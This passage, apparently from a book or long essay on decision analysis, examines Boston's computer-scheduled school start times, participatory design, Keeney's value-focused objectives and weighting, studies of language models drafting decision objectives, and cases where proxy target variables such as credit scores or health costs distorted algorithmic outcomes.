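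The hardest case was the Henderson School, which teaches disabled children alongside others. The district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile pupils, yet the Henderson's start time would move from 8:30 to 7:15. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) describes a three-year-old there who was fed through a tube overnight and needed almost two hours to get ready. Another parent wondered whether anybody had thought about taking the school out of the calculation, a question that, like the villager's, requires no knowledge of optimisation.

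Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the schedule on 22 December. In his letter, which the Dorchester Reporter printed in full in *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he maintained that the plan would have met its academic goals but admitted that it disrupted families more than the district had intended.

The table applies Ulrich's questions to the plan. The last column gives answers an objecting parent might have offered. A teenager who had to be at school by 7:30 would have answered differently.

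| Question | How it was | How it ought to have been |
|---|---|---|
| **Motivation:** Who benefits? | Teenagers, young children getting home late, the district's budget | Also parents who can't change their hours |
| What is the purpose? | Healthier, fairer start times and cheaper buses | The same, without upending family routines |
| What counts as improvement? | Numbers of students at good times, bus costs | Also the size of each change and the cost of childcare |
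| **Power:** Who can change that measure? | School officials | Officials, after families have seen a draft |
| What do they control? | Start times, bus routes, exceptions | Also after-school places |
| What is outside their control? | Parents' jobs, the demand for buses | The same, with the bus budget open to debate |
| **Knowledge:** Who counts as an expert? | MIT researchers, sleep scientists, district staff | Also parents and head teachers |
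| What knowledge counts? | Sleep research, bus data, survey answers | Also how families get through a morning |
| What is supposed to guarantee success? | A vast search, after wide consultation | A trial of the draft with the schools that would move most |
| **Legitimacy:** Who speaks for those left out? | District staff, through a study of effects by race | Also advocates and interpreters |
| How can they contest the plan? | Protest or change schools | Appeal before the vote |
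| Which view of the matter prevails? | Start times are a benefit to share out across the city | They are also something families have built their lives around |

### Two meanings of a fair schedule

The district and the civil rights groups both said they wanted equity. Under the old schedule, 39 per cent of white students started between 8:00 and 9:00, a larger share than in any other group. Under the new schedule, about 54 per cent of each major racial group would start in that window. By that measure the plan was fairer, and nearly everyone had a better chance of starting at those times.

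In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*, the local NAACP and two other organisations looked only at elementary pupils. More than two-thirds of Black and Latino pupils, and almost 80 per cent of Asian ones, would start before 8:00 or after 9:00. Both sets of figures can be right, since the good start times went largely to high schools. The groups also argued that even equally shared disruption would burden families of colour more, because parents of colour more often have low-paid jobs with fixed hours and can't pay for care when school ends at 1:15.

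One elementary school charged $325 a month per child for after-school care. At that price, over a ten-month school year, new care for about 4,600 children would cost their parents $15 million, the highest estimate of the district's yearly savings. This figure is rough, and other families would have needed less care than before. The district counted its own savings but not what parents would pay, so the search treated a schedule that moved costs from the city to households as if it had removed them.

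### How the designers and critics explain the failure

Bertsimas's explanation was that "when your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture" (quoted in K-12 Dive). His former students Martin and Delarue now put it differently. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) says the plan failed because stakeholders felt excluded from the process. Delarue told UVA Darden that good optimisation matters, but it matters more to let the people who know a school district explore what is possible and what they want.

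Joi Ito, who directed the MIT Media Lab, criticized the plan at first. In December 2017 he and Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union argued in the Boston Globe that the city's politics were at fault, not the algorithm. A few months later they met the designers, and Ito came to think the plan had been better than the schedule it would have replaced. He believed most people would have agreed if they had understood its purpose.

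That may be optimistic. The Regulatory Review's article acknowledges that the change might have been unacceptable to too many families however well anyone explained it. Goodman also points out that the team could have run the search again with more weight on keeping times stable, or on families with children at several schools, though the result would have been somewhat less equitable. Nobody had asked the designers for a tool that would show a family how changing one school's time would affect the other schools, so they had no reason to build one.

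These accounts call for different remedies. More meetings and clearer charts might have been enough if parents merely felt excluded, but the plan needed different objectives if it left out something that mattered to them. The evidence favours the second account, though not by a wide margin. Wu's one-hour limit was a specific demand that a programmer could have added as a constraint, and Ito reports that the team could have ruled out some of the most extreme changes. Running the search with the limit would have shown its effect on bus costs and teenagers' sleep, which the council could then have debated.

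Delarue and Martin got a second chance in San Francisco, where they and Zhen Lian worked with a district of 133 schools. A cruder estimate of bus costs let them produce a schedule in tens of seconds, rather than the half hour it took in Boston. They then gave people a spreadsheet for searching a few thousand good schedules by ticking the constraints they cared about. The district settled on new times by April 2021 and saved nearly $5.5 million a year. A survey a year later suggested that most elementary school parents and staff approved.

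Other conditions also made the change easier in San Francisco. A new state law required later starts, and families had already lost their old routines because the schools were teaching online. It is also unclear how many more people gained a say. UVA Darden describes the spreadsheet as a tool for policymakers, while Drossman and colleagues say that principals and parents used such tools too. If mainly policymakers used it, San Francisco gave more control to people who were already involved, and the people affected were fortunate that those officials served them well.

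### Participation in AI projects

Boston heard from more than 10,000 people, so the number taking part is a poor measure of how much they could change. Many American school districts ask every family to rank schools, and an algorithm assigns places from the rankings. Families take part in large numbers every year, under rules they didn't write. *Optimization Meets Participation*, a proposal for redrawing San Francisco's school zones with the help of language models, notes that planners typically ask people for their preferences before showing them any feasible map, which limits how much the answers can affect the result. Boston's survey also asked for preferences before showing people feasible options.

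Research on AI design more broadly finds that people are often consulted but rarely share control. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Yang and colleagues examined published projects that described themselves as participatory and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. Most of the projects consulted people about limited parts of a design, and few let them decide what the system was for or whether to build it. In *Going Public* (2023), Groves and colleagues interviewed 12 people about commercial AI laboratories and heard that participation was expensive, scattered across each company and rarely rewarded.

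Neither study measures how often hospitals or councils ask the public about the aim of the systems they run. They probably ask less often than the teams in the published projects did, because a team that consults nobody has no reason to write a paper on participation. There are partial exceptions. An advisory council of welfare recipients in Amsterdam questioned whether the city should score applicants for fraud at all. The American organ transplant network has asked the public how to weigh its goals, though not which goals to have.

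Even tests of participatory tools can leave the public out. Drossman and colleagues studied chat assistants that help someone choose start times for ten San Francisco schools. Real principals and parents would have been too slow and costly, so language models played them in nearly 3,500 conversations, each with a hidden score for every possible schedule. The assistants found the best schedule 65 per cent of the time over a whole conversation, compared with 17 per cent in a single exchange. But the only possible decisions were the 59,049 ways to assign one of three start times to each school, so a simulated parent who really needed after-school care could not get it.

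### If every boundary leaves somebody out

An official might reply that any plan would fail Ulrich's questions. Someone always goes unconsulted, such as the driver stuck behind the school bus or the pupils who start next year. Consulting more people doesn't solve this, because deciding whom to add is another boundary judgement, as Ulrich says. He also denies that any method can find the right boundaries. People can state their boundaries openly, and then a legitimate public process has to choose among them.

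This answers the charge that the method pretends to be neutral, but it doesn't help a busy official decide when to stop asking. A workable rule is to ask whether including someone would change which option looks best. This is close to Ulrich's view, borrowed from the philosopher Charles Peirce, that the meaning of a claim lies in the difference it makes. The official can safely leave out the driver behind the bus, who loses a minute under almost any schedule, but not the parents with fixed working hours, because counting the burden on them might well have led to a different schedule. The rule isn't perfect, because sometimes nobody knows what a group would have said until someone asks them.

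### Who turns up

Wide consultation can also favour people who are already organised. The MIT team showed Ito a photograph of the protesting parents, nearly all of whom were white, in a district where about 15 per cent of families were white. The designers had also noticed that most of the critics at the committee meeting came from wealthier parts of the city. Families who liked the new times had little reason to attend. A petition carried more weight that month than the interests of the thousands of teenagers who lost a later start when Chang withdrew the plan.

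We can't tell from the photograph whom the protesters spoke for. The NAACP also opposed the plan, on behalf of families who might have been at work during the meeting, and critics in the Bay State Banner article wanted a process that included parents who needed translation. But the NAACP is also an organisation, and none of these accounts includes a poll of Black or Latino parents on the final schedule. Most of them might have accepted the deal.

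The objection is stronger against protest than against consultation in general. Protest comes late, when particular families can see from a published list exactly what they will lose, while the gains are still known only as averages. Ito suggests deliberative polling, in which a representative sample of residents studies the choices and debates them for several days. The angriest people can't pack a sample, and it would include parents who never go to meetings. It would still miss small groups. A random panel of 200 Boston parents would have one or two from a typical school, and quite possibly no parent from the Henderson whose child is fed through a tube. Someone would have to invite such a parent on purpose, and Ulrich's question about who speaks for those left out is meant to prompt that invitation.

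## Stating objectives and criteria

People who have a say in a decision still have to work out what they want from it, in enough detail to compare options. Boston's survey asked parents which start times they preferred, but most families care about start times because they affect whether children get enough sleep and whether somebody is home when school ends.

### Values before options

Ralph Keeney, an American decision analyst, thinks people usually work in the wrong order, finding options before they ask what they want from them. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, he recommends that they first state what they care about and then look for options that would achieve it. They can go back and forth between the two steps, since a new option may remind someone of an objective they had forgotten. Keeney gives the example of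 air pollution standards. The people who draft them have usually concentrated on parts per million of each pollutant, but if they asked the public what mattered, they would also hear about health, visibility and jobs.

According to a summary of Keeney's 1992 book *Value-Focused Thinking*, a facilitator starts a list of objectives by asking people what they would wish for if they had no constraints, what makes a particular option very good or very bad, and what is wrong with the present arrangements. Each person answers separately so that the first speaker's ideas don't influence everyone else's.

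The group then asks of each item, "Why is this objective important?" If the answer is another objective, the item is a means. Suppose an environmental agency wants to cut carbon monoxide emissions. It wants this so that there is less of the gas in the air, people breathe in less of it, and fewer fall ill. Nobody needs a further reason to avoid illness, so the questions can stop there. Each step also brings in more options. An agency that cares only about emissions can clean up engines, but one that cares about illness can also move traffic away from schools or hand out home carbon monoxide alarms.

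People can ask "why" too often. Somebody choosing dinner could keep asking until they reached quality of life, but most of what they can do about their quality of life has nothing to do with dinner. People also stop asking at different points. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) notes that some students want knowledge only because it might raise their salary, while others want it for itself.

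Means objectives are still useful for thinking up options. *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) describes a hypothetical list of 30 objectives, of which 19 help people create options but only five go into the formal comparison.

### Nine properties of a good set

Keeney also listed nine properties that a set of fundamental objectives should have. The definitions below follow the wording that Jay Simon and Johannes Siebert gave a language model in *ChatGPT vs. Experts* when testing whether it could write such a set. The ambulance service is a made-up example.

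| Property | Requirement | How an ambulance service might break it |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | Every objective is needed to find the best option | Listing the colour of the vehicles |
| Controllable | The choice of option can affect each objective | Listing "fewer heart attacks in the county" |
| Complete | The set covers everything that might reasonably affect the choice | Forgetting the safety of the crews |
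| Measurable | Each objective has a clear, unambiguous scale | Listing "a world-class service" |
| Operational | People can get the information they need to assess the options | Relying on survival figures that no hospital keeps |
| Decomposable | People can assess each objective separately and then combine the results | Separating the chance of a breakdown from the harm it would do |
| Nonredundant | Nothing counts twice | Listing both safety and response time |
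| Concise | Similar objectives appear as a group | Listing injuries to arms, legs and heads separately |
| Understandable | Everyone concerned can follow it, with little jargon | Listing "minimise the 90th-percentile interval" |

Some of these properties conflict, since adding objectives to make a set complete makes it less concise. A hierarchy helps if the lower objectives are parts of the higher one rather than ways of achieving it. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British civil servants, divides "maximise training capacity" into indoor and outdoor capacity. "Maximise number of trainers" doesn't belong under that objective, because hiring trainers is only one way to increase capacity.

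Each objective at the bottom of the hierarchy needs a criterion, and choosing one can involve a value judgement. A service that wants to minimise loss of life could count deaths, so that a ten-year-old's death and an eighty-year-old's count equally. If it instead counted expected years of life lost, which Keeney puts at 66 for the child and 6 for the eighty-year-old, the child's death would count eleven times as much.

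### Adding up the scores

When objectives conflict, decision analysts often combine them with an *additive value function*:

V(a) = Σ wᵢvᵢ(a)

Here a is an option, and vᵢ(a) is its score on objective i, from 0 for the worst level under consideration to 1 for the best. The weight wᵢ is how much that objective counts, and the weights add up to 1. The total is the sum of each score multiplied by its weight.

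Equal improvements in performance can add different amounts to a score. In the Government Analysis Function's fictional crisis centre, going from 80 to 100 calls answered an hour adds 50 points out of 100, but going from 180 to 200 adds only about ten. To draw the curve that relates call rates to scores, an analyst asks people which rate lies halfway in value between the worst and the best, then asks for the halfway point on each side of it.

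Adding weighted scores is valid only if the criteria have *mutual preferential independence*, meaning that how much of one criterion people would give up for more of another doesn't depend on the level of a third. Suppose a bus passenger would wait ten extra minutes for a cheaper fare if the stop has a shelter, but only two if it doesn't. The trade-off between waiting and fare then depends on the shelter, so no fixed set of weights can describe the passenger's preferences. In a workshop, the warning sign is someone saying "it depends" instead of stating a preference.

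The usual remedy is to restate the objectives. In a 2014 study of energy use in the US Department of Defense, Simon and two colleagues did this by combining the likelihood of an attack and the size of its effects into a single objective, vulnerability. Halving the likelihood matters far more if the attack would close a base than if it would put out a street lamp.

People often make the mistake of weighting objectives by how important they are in general. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a 2024 supplement to the British Treasury's handbook on appraising policies, uses the example of buying a family car. Safety is very important, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, it should have a low weight because it does little to help the buyer choose between them.

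*Swing weighting* avoids the mistake. The group considers the swing from the worst to the best level on each criterion and gives 100 points to the swing that matters most to them. They score the others relative to it, so a swing that matters half as much gets 50. Dividing each score by the total gives the weights, which would be 0.67 and 0.33 if there were only these two criteria.

When the weights on criteria depend on the range of the available options, a machine that generates new options can make those weights out of date. Suppose a committee sets its weights when the plans under consideration cost between £6 million and £9 million, and a search then finds one for £3 million. The range in cost is now £6 million instead of £3 million. If each pound matters as much as before, the weight on cost should double relative to the others. The committee can avoid this by fixing a wide range for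 each criterion before the search starts.

### Counting safety twice

Suppose the ambulance service is comparing two plans. Plan A adds stations around the county, while plan B keeps the present ones and costs less. A high score on cost means a cheap plan. (The British guidance would keep cost out of the sum and compare it with the benefits afterwards, but including it here keeps the arithmetic short.)

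| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Cost | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Response time | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| **Total:** safety and cost, equal weights | 0.55 | **0.60** |
| **Total:** all three, equal weights | **0.67** | 0.50 |
| **Total:** safety ¼, response time ¼, cost ½ | 0.575 | 0.575 |

Plan B scores higher on safety and cost alone. Adding response time, a sensible-sounding criterion for an ambulance service, puts plan A well ahead, even though neither plan has changed. Fast ambulances matter because they save lives, and the safety score already includes those lives. With three equal weights, two-thirds of the total now depends on safety or on something that produces it.

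Splitting safety's original weight between safety and response time only partly solves the problem. Plan A leads by more on response time than on safety, perhaps because a few minutes make no difference to most patients, so the split still helps plan A enough to produce the tie in the last row. The better solution is to leave response time out of the sum.

A paramedic might object that speed also matters to a patient who will survive anyway but is lying on the pavement with a broken hip. That is a good reason for the service to add reducing time in pain as an objective, and it should score the plans on that rather than on response time. Asking why response time matters would have revealed this objective.

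Double counting would do more damage in a computer search than in a choice between two plans. An algorithm that maximised the three-part sum would produce plans that spend money on extra speed even when it saves no one else, and the committee would see only those plans.

### Whether the weights are too precise

A total of 0.60 against 0.55 depends on numbers that people came up with in a meeting, so it is less exact than it looks. The Government Analysis Function acknowledges that people may give different ratings the next time they are asked how strongly they prefer something, though they are much more consistent when they only rank things. They may also have had no view about the weights until somebody asked.

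Small changes in the weights can also change which option wins. In the Treasury supplement's illustration, option A beats option C by 85 points to 78.5. When the group raises the weight on one of the four criteria from 50 to 60 per cent and trims two others, C wins by 83 to 82.5. A single score can change the result as well. An earlier table in the supplement gives C 40 points on the first criterion instead of 80, presumably an unintended inconsistency, and with that score A would have won comfortably under either set of weights.

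But a committee that refuses to use numbers still has to trade one objective against another. If it accepts the ambulance scores and picks plan A, it has in effect given safety a weight of more than 5/9, or about 56 per cent, the point where the two plans tie. Members who do use weights don't have to agree on whether safety should get 60 per cent or 75, because plan A scores higher either way. They can limit their debate to whether the weight should be above or below 56 per cent. If one plan is better on every criterion, they don't need weights at all.

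The objection is therefore strong against treating the total as a measurement, but much weaker against using it to find which disagreements matter. The British government took a similar position on public spending in 2024, when it allowed officials to use the method to narrow a long list of options but required cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis for the shortlist.

Testing different weights has a more serious limit, which is that it can't reveal an objective that nobody wrote down.

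### What people leave out

Bond and colleagues wanted to know how many of their own objectives people can list. In the first of three studies, MBA students imagined choosing a business school and wrote down everything that mattered to them. They then ticked the objectives that were relevant to them on a master list of 28 possible objectives, and marked which of these they had already written down in some form.

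Among the 62 students who completed the task correctly, the average student ticked 13.6 objectives and had missed 7.6 of them. Many of the missed objectives were important, and 71 per cent of the students had missed at least one of their own top five. A second study, with 70 executive MBA students, gave similar results. This time the students ranked their objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves, and 35 per cent had missed the one they ranked first.

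These students had already chosen a business school, whereas the 28 students in the third study were still looking for a summer internship. They had a week to think about their objectives and could consult other people, but they still missed an average of 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked. On a nine-point scale of importance, they rated the missed objectives 6.8 on average and the ones they had listed 7.4. The abstract says that people omitted "nearly half" of their objectives, but the average was slightly over half in all three studies.

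Keeney found much the same in a company. In 1995 he interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each on what Seagate Software should try to achieve. The company was new and had been assembled from about a dozen others. The executives named an average of 14 specific objectives each and 39 together, and the managers agreed that the combined list described what the company wanted.

People may have ticked objectives such as "allows me to meet interesting people" only because the master list suggested them. The researchers partly guarded against this by adding a bogus objective, mentoring other employees, to the internship students' lists before the students rated them. It scored only 2.9, so the students weren't simply approving of everything. But the ratings can't show whether people already had an objective or formed it on reading the list. The studies also didn't test whether people with longer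 lists make better decisions, as the paper acknowledges.

### What helps people list more

In their 2010 paper, Bond and colleagues first asked students why they had missed so many of their objectives for buying a poster. About half of those who gave a usable answer said they had thought too narrowly, and about a third said they hadn't thought hard enough. The earlier studies supported the first explanation. The researchers sorted the business-school objectives into four categories and found that students had listed more than expected in their best category and far fewer than expected in their worst, which suggests that they got stuck on one part of the subject.

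The researchers then tried several remedies. In the largest experiment, 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship and then got a second chance. Students who were only asked to review their lists added about half an objective on average. Others added 2.8 after reading a warning that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives at first. When the warning came with a request for at least three, six or nine more, students added 3.1, 3.9 and 4.9, respectively. The added objectives were as important to the students as the original ones.

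Categories such as "tangible benefits" also helped on the second attempt, though not reliably more than the warning alone. People given categories from the start listed more objectives but missed as many as people without categories.

In another experiment, students who saw four sample objectives for choosing a business school did not list significantly more of their own than students who saw none, and they missed more of the objectives on the master list (10.8 versus 7.9). The samples were mostly about reputation and ranking, which probably kept the students' attention on those topics.

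A list of objectives written by somebody else can help or hinder people, depending on when they see it. A long list lets them recognise objectives they forgot, but if they see even a few examples first, they may not look beyond them. This matters for anyone who asks a chatbot before thinking about what they want.

### Experts' lists against a language model's

Simon and Siebert tested whether a language model can write an organisation's objectives. They took six papers from the journal *Decision Analysis* in which experts had carefully set out objectives for evacuating large buildings, appraising junior soldiers, defence energy, cybersecurity, automated driving and early drug development. For each paper, they gave the model two prompts. In the simple one, they asked for a set of objectives in a sentence or two. In the detailed one, they added the nine properties and told the model to give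 fundamental objectives, not means.

GPT-4o Mini generated all 12 lists, although the publisher's announcement, INFORMS's *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* (2025), names the larger GPT-4o. The two researchers separately scored each list on each property from 1 to 7. Their scores agreed closely, and they resolved the differences. At least one author of each original paper then checked the scores.

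Next they tried two more techniques on the cybersecurity and drug cases. One was to add Keeney's advice on how to think of objectives, such as making a wish list. The other was to criticise the first answer and ask for a better one, without giving away the solution. The table shows the median scores for the original 12 lists and the results for each case when they combined the two techniques.

| Property | Median, 12 lists | Cybersecurity: detailed prompt → both techniques | Drug development: detailed prompt → both techniques |
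|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | 3 | 2.5 → 5.5 | 4 → 5.5 |
| Controllable | 5 | 4.5 → 5.5 | 5.5 → 6 |
| Complete | 2.75 | 3 → 4 | 5 → 4.5 |
| Measurable | 5 | 4 → 5 | 6 → 6 |
| Operational | 5 | 4 → 5 | 6 → 6 |
| Decomposable | 2.75 | 1.5 → 4.5 | 3 → 4.5 |
| Nonredundant | 3 | 2 → 5 | 2.5 → 5 |
| Concise | 2 | 2 → 4.5 | 2 → 5 |
| Understandable | 6.25 | 5 → 6.5 | 6.5 → 6 |

The individual objectives were mostly fine, but the lists as a whole were poor. Nearly every list had 20 items, many of them means rather than ends. For automated driving, for example, the language model listed minimising response time, which matters because it prevents crashes. The long lists still had gaps. Both lists for evacuating a building omitted the risks to rescuers and the effects on friends and relatives.

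Explaining the nine properties made surprisingly little difference. The detailed prompt raised only 15 of the 54 scores, most of them by half a point, and lowered six. The two further techniques each helped modestly, and together they cut both lists to six objectives and removed much of the overlap. Completeness hardly improved, though, and in the drug case it fell. Experts also supplied the criticism, so someone who doesn't already know what a means objective is would find it hard to do the same.

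Keeney, who wrote the evacuation paper, said of its two lists, "Both lists are better than most individuals could create." He added that neither was fit for a serious analysis because they included means as well as ends. The study can't confirm his first point, since it included no lists by ordinary people. It also didn't score the experts' own sets on the same scale. The researchers weren't quite neutral judges, because Simon had co-written the defence energy paper and Siebert the one on drug development. But the language model's lists scored best for completeness in those two cases, so there is no obvious sign that the two favoured their own work. In the energy case, the experts had taken their objectives from public documents that the language model may also have seen.

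The low scores also reflect the purpose of the test, because a list full of means is a bad basis for adding up scores but may be quite a good starting point for thinking up options.

### Putting the two lists together

Simon and Siebert recommend a procedure in four steps:

1. People write their own list, and only then does a language model write one, so that its ideas don't anchor theirs.
2. People merge the lists by hand and keep what is essential and doesn't overlap.
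3. The language model improves the wording of each objective, and people then group similar ones and remove means.
4. People check the whole set against the decision, and go back if something is wrong.

They demonstrated this on defence energy, using a list of nine objectives invented to stand in for a human's and a list of 12 from the language model. The merged list had nine objectives, and the final list had six. They noted that even one of these six, reducing the vulnerability of supplies, might be only a means to an end for the department's leaders.

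The merged list left out two of the human objectives, creating energy jobs at home and avoiding political friction. The first might be covered by "net economic impact", which is on the final list, but nothing there clearly covers the second. A senator whose state has a power station might have kept both. Deciding what is "essential" is a boundary judgement, and the procedure leaves it to whoever does the merging.

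### Results with other models

Simon and Siebert also ran some of the prompts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-2, with broadly similar results. Gemini's lists were shorter but still contained overlap. Two of its six objectives for defence energy, using more renewable energy and relying less on fossil fuels, are nearly the same, and both are probably means rather than ends.

In June 2025, Bohanec, Rajkovič and Rajkovič asked two other models, ChatGPT-o3 and DeepSeek-V3, for help in choosing an electric car in Slovenia for up to €35,000 (*Utilizing Large Language Models for Supporting Multi-Criteria Decision Modelling Method DEX*). In about a minute, each model produced a long, organised list of criteria, which the researchers thought could save days or even weeks of work. They considered this the most important contribution of language models to such decisions.

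But DeepSeek's list repeated the ambulance service's mistake. It included both range and battery size, with a note that a larger battery gives more range but may cost more. Price was also on the list, so a buyer who scored all three would count the battery's benefits and drawbacks twice.

ChatGPT did worse in the later steps. It helped build a set of rules for judging the cars, then used different rules to evaluate the cars. In another session it got a simple weighted sum wrong, giving 3.15 instead of 3.2. The researchers also warn that the preferences a language model suggests are generalised from many documents, so buyers have to insist on their own preferences.

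Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, and they may well follow the agreed rules and do the sums correctly. But a language model can't work out through better reasoning whether a particular buyer would give up 50 kilometres of range for a bigger boot. The buyer has to state that preference, with or without being asked.

Some newer systems take their objectives from the people concerned. In *LAMDA*, a language model reads a description or discussion and draws an influence diagram, which shows how choices, uncertainties and values affect one another. People still need to review the diagram. In tests on typical decisions under risk, *LAMDA* led to better choices than a language model made alone. Its developers also applied it to disease-control experts' discussions of a hypothetical pandemic.

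Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, used people's objectives to guide the search itself. Eleven stakeholders at a large university said what they wanted from a carbon-free energy supply, and a computer model generated 691 options that reflected those interests. The stakeholders' preferences then helped to select the most relevant options. This is close to the order Keeney recommends, but if the eleven forgot as many of their objectives as Bond's students did, the forgotten objectives could not have guided the search.

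## When a measurable stand-in replaces the objective

Even an objective that everybody remembers may be hard to measure. An employer wants good sales staff, but its personnel files don't show who is good. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, point out that the employer may therefore use sales as a proxy, defining a good employee as one who sells a lot, because sales are easy to monitor. If the employer builds a model to screen applicants, the model's target variable is then each applicant's future sales. By that measure, someone who spends afternoons helping new colleagues looks worse than someone who never does.

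A model's target variable is usually a proxy, but people also use proxies without a model, as when a manager awards bonuses by sales. The choice of target can disadvantage some groups even if nobody intends it. For example, police forces that want to predict crime often use arrests as the target, and arrests are a racially biased record of who commits crimes. The test records contain the same bias as the training records, so the model can pass its test and still be wrong about crime. A target may also be harder to predict for one group from the available data, so the model makes more mistakes about that group.

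Sometimes the target fits the objective well, but the objective itself is the problem. Some American universities predict how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enrol. Passi and Barocas quote a journalist's example of a university splitting a $20,000 scholarship, enough to cover one poor student's tuition, among four richer applicants. Each of the four pays the remaining $15,000 a year, so the university collects $240,000 over four years. A more accurate model would only help the university do this more effectively.

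### From good leads to a credit score of 500

Passi and Barocas also studied how a target variable took shape. For six months in 2017, one of them worked as a data scientist at a large American internet company, interviewing staff and taking field notes. A subsidiary, CarCorp (all names in their account are pseudonyms), collected details of people who wanted to finance a car but had bad credit or little credit history, and sold these details, called leads, to car dealers. Brian, a project manager, wanted to use data science to improve the "quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

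The business team had several ideas about what made a good lead. Some members thought it depended on the person's salary, and others on whether the dealer had the car the person wanted. They all agreed that a good lead brings the dealer business. Ron, a business analyst, said they had narrowed this down to how likely someone was to buy a car, or get finance for one, once CarCorp sent them to a dealer. Dealers approve loans by different rules, so the two teams set out to match each person with the dealer most likely to approve their loan.

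A model can learn to do that only from dealers' past decisions. CarCorp processed nearly two million leads in 2017 alone, but dealers had little incentive to report whom they had approved, and few did. The data scientists said that matching was impossible without these records and told the business team to invest in collecting them. Meanwhile, both teams looked for something they could predict with the data they already had.

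Credit scores looked promising because dealers rely on them heavily. Two people with the same age, income and housing costs can have very different scores, and a dealer may be able to finance only one of them. CarCorp had scores for about a tenth of its leads, and the business team wondered whether machine learning could predict the rest. But the company couldn't legally get exact scores from credit bureaus without each person's consent, so it had to use approximate ranges from other firms. These ranges overlapped, since one firm might use 476–525 where another used 451–500. While Alex, a data scientist, was trying to reconcile them, the business analysts suggested using only two groups, above 500 and below, because according to market research and trade wisdom, a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of approval.

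| A good lead is one that… | Who proposed this | Why |
|---|---|---|
| keeps dealers buying from CarCorp | Brian | CarCorp loses income when dealers leave |
| a dealer can finance | The business team | Its members needed a definition they could all accept |
| a particular dealer is likely to approve | Both teams | Dealers have different rules |
| has a high credit score | The business team | Few dealers shared their decisions |
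| has a credit score above 500 | Business analysts | The available scores came in overlapping ranges |

Too many leads fell in the 476–525 range, which includes people on both sides of the cut-off. Alex tried many ways of separating the two groups, but the models did little better than chance. A colleague found free tax statistics by postcode, which didn't help. The credit bureau Experian sold richer data, but Alex couldn't tell whether it would help without buying it, and the company decided not to buy it. Two months later the project stopped.

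CarCorp ended up trying to work out which people with bad credit had a score above 500, although nobody ever decided that this was the company's problem. Each person had fixed a difficulty with the previous version of the problem, usually sensibly. Ron explained the failure in terms of the final version, saying that there are a thousand reasons for bad credit and that CarCorp's data couldn't capture them, though Brian had originally asked for something else.

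Small losses can add up along such a chain. Suppose each stand-in has a correlation of 0.8 with what it replaces, and the errors at each step are unrelated. After three substitutions (quality to financeability, then to dealers' decisions, then to credit scores), the correlation with quality is 0.8³, or about 0.51, although a check of only the latest step would still show 0.8.

The change also mattered to the people looking for cars. Matching would have given nearly all of them some chance of reaching a dealer. With the cut-off, people with scores below 500 might never have reached one, even though some dealers may have lent to people like them before. Passi and Barocas don't conclude that matching was fairer, because it would have copied any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions, whereas the cut-off might have led dealers to consider people they used to turn away. The staff never explicitly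 debated which was fairer, and the borrowers were, in Ulrich's terms, affected but not involved.

This was a single project, which the researchers chose because it clearly showed the work of formulating the problem, though they noticed similar behaviour in other projects at the company. It stopped before it could harm any borrowers. CarCorp could have kept the target closer to Brian's aim by giving dealers a reason to share their decisions, but that would have taken money and time.

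### A hospital score that predicted spending

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. They had the software's inputs and scores, and the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

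The software was meant to find people with great health needs, but its target variable was how much each patient's care would cost the following year. It predicted this from a year of the patient's insurance claims, without their race. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3 per cent of scores for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

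At the score where patients automatically got a place, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function than white patients with the same score. Yet the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5 per cent of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

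The two findings are consistent because Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but people also need transport and time off work to see a doctor, and discrimination or mistrust may keep some away. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore tend to rank a Black patient below an equally sick white patient.

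Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a list without this gap. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatic places from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, but no working model produced that list. In a separate experiment, they trained three new models that differed only in their target variable, and tested them on patients kept out of the training data. The table describes each model's top 3 per cent. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

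| Target variable | Black share of patients | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Each model did best on its own target and reasonably well on the others, so a buyer who compared them on accuracy might have thought the choice didn't matter. But the share of the patients who were Black nearly doubled from the first model to the last. Asking which model was most accurate also makes little sense without specifying what it was supposed to predict.

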